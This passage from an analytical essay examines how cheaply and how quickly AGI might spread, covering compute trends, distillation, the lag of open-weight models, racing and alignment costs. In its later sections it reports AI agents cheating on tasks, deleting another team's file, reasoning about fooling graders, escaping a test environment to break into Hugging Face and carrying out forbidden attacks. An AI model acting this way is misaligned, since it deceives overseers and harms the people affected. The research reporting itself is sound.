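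They explain this by saying that some innovations save more as compute increases. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a stricter standard, which takes more compute with either design. Extending this trend to the amounts of compute used in 2023 gives a total gain from all innovations of about 3,360-fold. Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the move to Transformers, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. For a builder limited to 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

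Economists have started to model how the benefits of better algorithms depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has largely favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until its owner has enough compute to exploit it.

The evidence is only suggestive. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude from tiny experiments and did not themselves test improvements in data or post-training. He also notes that AI systems had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily. Better data may even favour small builders. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting text matters most for small models, because a large model has room to absorb poor text as well as good.

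Even if the objection is right, a small builder who copies a very large system still benefits from gains that appear only at large scale, because the saving is relative to the huge amount of compute the original needed. But as the necessary compute shrinks, each further improvement applies to a smaller training run and saves a smaller share of the compute, so the cost would fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose, with invented cut-offs, that *a* is 10 until the price reaches $100 million, 3 until it reaches $10 million, and 1.6 after that. The fall from a billion dollars to a million then takes 5.3 years, about twice as long as with a constant *a* of 10.

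Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the measured rate depends on the starting point, which is probably a bigger problem for simple extrapolation. In one of their examples, a series of ever larger modern models gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers. The first builder of AGI will already be using the Transformer or something better, so the savings from adopting it will not be repeated. How fast AGI gets cheaper depends on what people, or AI systems, discover after the first one exists, and past averages are only a rough guide to that.

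### Starting from somebody else's model

The cost falls steadily in the formula, but developers can cut it all at once by reusing an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of its training compute. At the illustrative rate of a factor of 4.2 a year, that saving equals nearly two and a half years of ordinary progress. Kembery's example of a looser form of reuse is Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style material written by a larger OpenAI model and matched or beat rivals about twice their size on some tests.

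Estimates of efficiency usually count only the compute that went into the smaller model and leave out the compute used to train its teacher. This omission is an error when measuring progress in algorithms, but it gives a figure closer to the right one for the proliferation argument, since the later builder does not pay for the teacher. Distillation requires a model that already exists, and Ho notes that it makes known capabilities cheaper without giving access to higher ones.

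Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a newcomer who starts from one can skip most of the training. Pilz and colleagues stress that developers cannot undo the release of such a model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

### Reaching a capability first, and running it at scale

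The cost of being first, by contrast, has risen. A leader has to pay for experiments that fail, whereas a follower knows that success is possible and often has some idea how it was done. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing bill of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. That covers far more than a single training run, but it shows why the formula cannot predict when AGI will arrive. The formula applies only to repeating what somebody has already done. Even then, it leaves out the skilled staff needed to solve the difficult engineering problem of training a large model.

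Running a finished system is a separate expense. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long after a frontier model appears people can run an equally good one on a single gaming chip that costs less than $2,500. It compared the trend in scores for the best models of any size with the trend for the best open models that fit in the chip's memory, which holds about 40 billion parameters in compressed form. The average delay was 6 to 8 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and on a composite index, and about 12 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the delay in real use may be longer.

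This finding concerns access to working models rather than the ability to make them, since a well-funded developer had trained each one first. It also concerns only a single copy of a model. Prices for larger-scale use have fallen too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given amount of text from a model of equal performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer, move some of the cost from training to running. A commenter on Scher's post objected that training compute alone therefore no longer measures what a given ability costs.

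A small group that could afford to train an AGI might be able to run only a few copies, while a leading company ran millions. This limit is a serious handicap for someone who wants AGI as a workforce. It offers less protection against an accident, because an unaligned system that started on a few rented machines would have reason to acquire more, and the builder's budget would limit it only until it succeeded.

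## How quickly rivals catch up with the leading AI developers, and by what routes

Falling costs mean that many developers could eventually copy the first AGI. The first developer also needs to know how soon the first copy will arrive, because until then that developer can act alone. Yudkowsky forecast that five other actors would have the leader's capability within two years. Nobody can measure this delay for AGI, but researchers have repeatedly measured it for existing models.

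### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find when the frontier first matched its score on some test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 337 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day and shrinks when a follower releases a better model, so a figure from release day makes the follower look closer to the frontier than it usually is.

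Epoch AI averages over longer periods, using its own index, which combines many tests. For its May 2026 estimate, it took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This standard is lenient, since a follower can count as caught up while its score is still slightly lower. If the follower must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which covered the period since January 2023, was about three months, but it had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and used a somewhat different method. The increase from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that followers are falling further behind.

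Two government bodies run their own tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which is about the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in a 2026 report, and a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

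| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, general | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber | 4 months |
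| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general index | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before seeing any results, put the lag at eight months. The models scored similarly on contest mathematics, all at 90% or more. They differed more on tests such as PortBench, an unpublished set of tasks in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% there, against 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

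Across 17 tests, open models in 2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because followers tune their models to them or fail to remove the test questions from their training text. Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. People who run private tests often use open models through hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work less well than the original. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

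The lag also depends on the skill. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on 70 short cyber tasks, but almost seven months behind in long simulated attacks on whole networks. In 2025 the range had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's later estimate put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, half a year behind on Epoch AI's own index of about fifteen tests, most of them about turning a weakness into a working attack. Yet according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 had outscored the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one public test of finding known weaknesses.

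All these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached a follower's current level. How long the follower will take to reach today's frontier is known only once it gets there. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match them. In July the two institutes jointly tested an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a second test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

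Leaders also have models that nobody outside can test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released the related model Fable. If a follower matches a model 93 days after its release, and the leader had already held it privately for 114 days, the follower is almost seven months behind the leader. The gap is smaller if the follower also held back its own model. For the proliferation argument, this hidden period could be the most valuable part of the lead, since rivals would not yet know what they had to match.

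### What passes from leaders to followers

Most followers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Copying can do this only if it helps followers more than leaders, because a method that makes everyone's training three times as efficient leaves the tenfold disadvantage unchanged.

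Open-weight release transfers the most capability, because the recipient gets a finished model and needs only the hardware to run it. Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But this route depends on developers choosing to publish their models, and they sometimes change their policies. Meta argued publicly for open models in 2024, then moved towards closed ones, then planned to open some of them eventually. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Axios reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had first given GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but by October it was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Users also don't learn how to train the next model from having a released one, so open release increases the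 number of actors who can use a given capability faster than the number who can develop more advanced models.

Rivals learn methods from published research, and even a product announcement shows them that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon broke after the first had done so. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, from limited public information within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months, some using much less training compute. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that.

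A follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what the leaders have learned. Publication helps leaders as well as followers, since the leading companies read the academic literature and study their rivals' open models.

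Epoch AI sees the clearest advantage for followers in distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, whereas about 4 billion have been enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and the compute needed for a narrow skill by much more.

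The copies get worse as they get smaller. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics contest. Models distilled from it solved 72.6% at 32 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion and 28.9% at 1.5 billion. Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts than their scores elsewhere suggest. A follower who wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to let its model learn by trial and error, which takes its own equipment and compute. Leaders can also reserve their best models for themselves or for chosen customers, and then followers have nothing to distil. (Governments are trying to restrict the practice too, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that this and chip controls could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.)

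Researchers who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Some have gone from OpenAI to the much smaller French company Mistral, but the incentive to move to the leading American companies is probably stronger. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Staff movement therefore spreads ideas quickly without giving the poorer companies a lasting advantage. Epoch AI doubts that copied innovations of any kind could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

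Theft could remove the lag. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the leader's system, possibly before its release, without paying to train it. Stolen methods are worth less, because the thief still has to pay for a training run. In either case the thief needs enough hardware to use what they stole, and a stolen model goes out of date unless they can improve it. Comparisons of public scores would not reveal the theft if the thief kept the model private, so the measured lags don't show how long a secret would last. A lead of several months is worth little if a rival can steal the system in a day, which is one good reason for the tight security in MIRI's 2017 plan.

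Renting computers lets a company with money use chips that it doesn't own or could not legally import. It passes on no knowledge, but it helps to close the gap that the other routes leave open. Epoch AI lists cloud rental and smuggling among the ways Chinese developers might keep up despite export controls. Chip prices, chip supply and rules on remote access limit how much companies can rent. Some followers may come to need rented chips less. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its model LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). By the end of June 2026, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though use there is a poor measure of ability because low prices also attract customers.

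### How many developers are close behind

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" forecasts that five other actors will be able to build a world-destroying AI within two years of the first. Epoch AI's index also allows a rough test of that timing using GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and scores 126. By December 2024, 21 months later, at least five other organisations had released models with higher scores, which fits the forecast. By the end of January 2025 there were at least seven: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

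Later followers were faster. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was the frontier model at the end of May that year, with a score of 147.3. Five other organisations had passed it by the beginning of April 2026, in less than twelve months, and eight by the end of that month. Counting OpenAI, at least nine organisations were therefore within a year of the frontier in May 2026:

| Organisation | Best model by May 2026 | Score |
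|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 (beta) | 148.9 |

DeepSeek's and xAI's scores come from a slightly different edition of Epoch AI's index. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the order of the lower five means little. The count of organisations near the frontier also depends heavily on the cut-off. Four were within six months of the frontier, since only the top four in the table scored above 153.5, the level the frontier had reached by late November 2025.

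Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that xAI, which comes last in the table above, was second in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on that leaderboard. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the first to the fourth only about 53% of the time.

Amazon had joined the group by December 2026 with an open-weight model that Raschka puts 177 days behind, bringing the group to ten if the other nine have kept pace. Gul describes the frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but writes that dozens of Chinese companies are producing competitive models, among them ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote that many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly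 match the best open models, and that some of them had started only after DeepSeek's success.

All ten are in the United States or China, and nearly all are large companies or have raised a great deal of money. The number of capable actors has grown about as fast as the argument requires, but so far the new ones have been organisations that the US and Chinese governments could in principle regulate.

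### Why AGI might spread differently

Matching a model's test scores is easier than matching everything it can do. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to better software around Fable and largely to the limits of the tests. By definition, AGI can do most intellectual work, including the long and unfamiliar tasks on which models from trailing developers have tended to do worst.

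The gap also tends to reopen when a leader invents a new kind of model. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: larger models, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the second era, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which began the third. They find that the time has halved with each era, but this trend has only three points and they chose the tests separately for each era, so it can't support much of a forecast. If AGI requires another new method, followers would start from a wide gap again, although they would close it in months if the past pattern held.

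Today's lags also exist in a market where leaders sell access to their best models. A developer who had AGI and feared its spread could keep it private, which would stop distillation and make the method harder to guess. Compute might also matter more. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers have stayed close because the gap in compute has not changed much, and that American companies' new data centres could widen that gap over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing. A leader could also speed up its research by running more copies of a better AI, and a four-month lag would then cover far more progress than it does now.

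For these reasons, followers would plausibly be further behind the first AGI than they are behind today's leading models. The reasons are less reassuring about safety, because a follower can be dangerous without matching the leader.

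## Who would build AGI once it is cheap, and why some would build it unsafely

As the cost of building AGI fell, more groups would be able to build it, roughly in order of wealth. The leading AI companies would come first because they can pay for the failed experiments as well as the successful one. They expect enormous profits, and some of them also began with safety in mind. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that safety was one of Demis Hassabis's reasons for founding DeepMind.

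A rival state could pay for AGI almost as early if it feared falling behind militarily. It would also need chips and researchers, and the easiest way to get both is through a company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A company's project may therefore differ little from a government's by the time AGI arrives.

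Companies further behind the frontier, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, need products that can compete with those of better-known rivals. They can rent chips, copy published methods and distil other companies' models. Open-source groups, which include university laboratories, nonprofits and loose networks of volunteers, would build AGI later. Many of them believe that nobody should own a technology this important, and they can use donated computing power and one another's work.

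Small teams and individuals would be the last able to build AGI if they had to train a system from scratch, but a hobbyist who modifies an open-weight model on rented machines could start years earlier. People in this group might want an unrestricted assistant, a small business or just an interesting project, and a few would want to cause harm. Each group in this list is larger than the one before and harder to track.

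### The alignment tax

Any of these builders could make an unaligned system without wanting one. Making a system aligned may cost extra money, delay its release or reduce its performance, a burden called the *alignment tax*. Shah describes one form of it at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with other requirements. His team knows of many possible improvements but can make only a few at a time. He advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic about safety, even though he thinks they do care.

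The alignment tax burdens small builders more if it is a fixed cost than if it scales with the size of the project. If alignment adds 10% to the cost of training, every builder pays in proportion. If it requires a $10 million research team, it adds 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar project but makes a million-dollar project eleven times as expensive.

Some precautions take almost no effort. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and tested instructions not to cheat, for example by looking up the answers online. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions sometimes increased cheating in four models. A careless builder could prevent most of the cheating by adding a paragraph of instructions, but preventing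 the rest would take real work.

### Racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition affects the level of safety developers choose. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

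A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ represents how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety, so when μ is large, a team gets little advantage from giving up safety.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and that all of them choose the same *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

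*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams makes each one more reckless because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to fear from making its own unlikely victory more dangerous.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two matters. With *e* at 1, the leading team can afford exactly as much safety as it has lead, since with any more the second team could win by cutting its own precautions. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1:

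| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, knowledge alone raises the risk from zero to 42%. Today's developers are probably closest to the bottom row because of published test scores, although they can still hide unreleased models. Reducing enmity to *e* = 0.5 lowers the risks for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%.

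Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When μ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

The model supports the proliferation argument only indirectly, because its race ends with the first AI and only the winner's precautions matter, whereas the argument is about builders who come after a successful first AI. Later builders may have less reason to hurry, unless they are competing for customers or trying to restore a military balance. The model does suggest that having many competitors close behind the leader makes the first AGI more dangerous, which is bad for a plan that depends on the first AGI being aligned.

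Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team always gains speed by giving up safety. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objects that a system might need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. If so, those kinds of safety would help a team win.

Evidence that developers are racing in this way is mixed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Competition is an obvious explanation, but Shah gives another reason to avoid firm commitments: researchers keep changing their minds about what is safe. And *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) because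 of the behaviour its models were learning, which a company that cared only about winning would not have done.

### Disagreement, ignorance and selection

Builders may also take too few precautions because they think the danger is small. Experts who have studied the danger for years disagree widely about its size. Yudkowsky expects AGI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, while Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. A developer who agrees with Shah could reasonably spend less on alignment than Yudkowsky would demand, without being motivated by greed. If Yudkowsky is right, the result would be just as deadly as if the developer had been greedy or foolish.

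Others would take the danger seriously but use the wrong method. Shah gives the example of the text that language models first learn from. Two or three years before the interview, many people favoured including more alignment research, so that the model could help with that research later. Now they would rather filter it out, because it might teach the model to act like a malicious AI or to evade the safeguards it describes. A small team that followed the old advice would be doing what specialists now advise against, and the latest thinking may be inside companies that don't publish it.

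All of these problems are worse if anyone able to build AGI may do so, because the least worried actor then effectively decides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that twenty able actors estimate this risk independently. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and each actor will build only if its own estimate is below 5%. Each has about a 7% chance of going ahead, but the chance that at least one does is 75%.

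This overstates the problem if the actors talk to one another, or if the most optimistic one reconsiders because the other nineteen are holding back. It may understate the problem if people who think the risk is small are also more likely to enter the field.

### How much safety practice varies

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the clearest recent comparison of how models behave. For one of its tests, Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, as Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

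OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The table shows these results alongside the grades from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers assessed companies on 37 indicators, including governance, openness and plans for severe failures.

| Developer | Index grade | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
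| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Mistral and DeepSeek also failed the index, so the failing companies include one each from the United States, Europe and China. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules. The index's top four companies, with Meta fourth, are the same four that were within six months of the frontier in May 2026. This fits the worry that later arrivals will be less careful, although large companies can also more easily publish the policies that earn good grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades do not certify how safely a company's models behave.

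The differences in cheating are too large to be chance, but the exact figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's two results are further apart than the best results of any two companies in the table, so knowing who built a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in the material it reads.

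How often a model cheats on office tasks is weak evidence of whether a much more capable successor would try to take control. Shah argues that companies now train models on tasks lasting a week at most, which should teach them to grab short-term rewards rather than pursue ambitious long-term goals that would make them seek power. On that view, even a 62.8% cheating rate is mainly a sign of a bad product. But Faisal also mentions research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

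A low rate doesn't prove safety either. In experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that the cheating rate of agents that rarely cheated alone rose to 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing agents one at a time would miss this. A model that could tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test.

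*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety tests and calls for better ways to turn scores into probabilities of harm. Without such methods, nobody can convert a cheating rate into the chance *p* that a builder causes a catastrophe. The tests also miss the builders who matter most to the proliferation argument. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testing before release depends on companies volunteering access. A secret government project or a group of hobbyists might never volunteer it.

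### Whether careless builders would get alignment anyway

Shah has long argued that developers will deal with misalignment as part of their normal work. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. He reasoned that nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, so if systems improve gradually, researchers will see the problems in weaker systems first and fix them. He also expected more people to work on the problem as evidence of the danger grew.

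He also doubted that rational developers would race. A developer that goes a little faster gains a little more power but slightly raises the risk that everyone dies, including the developer, and he considered that a bad trade. In the racing model's terms, he thinks enmity (*e*) is small. With five teams, μ at 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, every team chooses complete safety if *e* is 0.4 or less. But if all capabilities are public, the risk is still 39% when *e* is 0.4 and 12% when it is 0.1, so low enmity does not remove the danger when the leaders are close.

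In 2025 Shah still saw "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. Progress in capabilities had been fairly smooth, and he expected AI that speeds up capabilities research to speed up alignment research too, because the two kinds of work are so similar.

This reasoning can extend to builders who never think about safety. An agent that deletes a colleague's files is hard to sell, so companies have a commercial reason to make their systems do what users intend. Once one company finds a method that works, that method could become part of the standard tools, and newcomers would have to deliberately avoid it. Someone who starts from an aligned open-weight model might not need to do any alignment work.

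Gray Swan's results give some support to the idea that good behaviour may spread to followers after a delay, as capabilities do. The four open-weight models it tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and the best of them came close to Claude Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1%. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a single comparison.

Other evidence is less encouraging. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that reason openly about fooling the program that grades them, and that sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it. Developers can see this problem and have a strong motive to solve it, but they have not yet fully solved it. Progress can also reverse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.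 Shah himself warns that the tendency to misbehave can change sharply from one model to the next, so companies need to test for it before each release.

Shah is right about the whole sequence of builders only if dangerous failures first appear in systems too weak to do irreparable damage, and the remedies keep working as systems grow stronger. The remedies must also reach nearly everyone able to build AGI, including those who see no need for them, whether through shared tools, customers' demands or penalties for carelessness. In 2019 he recognised how much depends on the first condition, and put the chance of doom at 70% if capabilities jumped suddenly, though he had much less confidence in that number.

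The proliferation argument can hold even if most builders behave as Shah expects. It requires only that alignment still seems unnecessary to a few builders, or is still too expensive or too hard for them to copy, and that their systems are strong enough to do irreversible harm. The argument fails if it turns out that an AGI can't work at all unless its builder gets alignment right. Present systems can't settle this, because many of them are useful enough to sell even though they still cheat.

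## Accidents and misuse as two reasons to stop later projects

People often conflate two worries about the spread of AGI. One is *misalignment proliferation*, in which a careless builder will lose control of its own system. The other is *misuse proliferation*, in which someone will order a working system to do great harm. Misuse could happen even if every AGI did exactly what its owner wanted. Yudkowsky's argument is about misalignment proliferation.

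Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, faced small versions of both problems in 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the website's systems, though nobody had asked them to. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the website was also hosting more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Those models are dangerous because they follow users' instructions even when the instructions are harmful.

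### Drawing the line

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, writes that people usually sort AI disasters by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its makers did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. The proliferation argument can treat misalignment and accident as one category, because in both cases the builder fails to get what it intended. This category also includes the case of a would-be dictator whose AGI escapes, since his plans make no difference once he can't carry them out.

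Grace doubts that the categories help much with specific scenarios. In her example, which AI Impacts published, a man called Bob gets a great business from an AI, the AI gets control of the future, and everyone else loses. The disaster depends on both a selfish owner and a misaligned system.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects that "accident" makes a painfully obvious risk sound unforeseeable, while "misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world. He expects most of the danger to come from ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves. He is right that blame doesn't divide neatly between the two categories. A commenter on his post added the case of two countries whose AGIs follow orders to fight a war and kill everyone in the crossfire, a result neither government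 wanted.

Whether the owner controlled the system matters for the proliferation argument because it determines what would have prevented the disaster. A better alignment method might have saved Krueger's reckless developer, but it would not have helped the people caught between the two armies.

### How the two dangers differ

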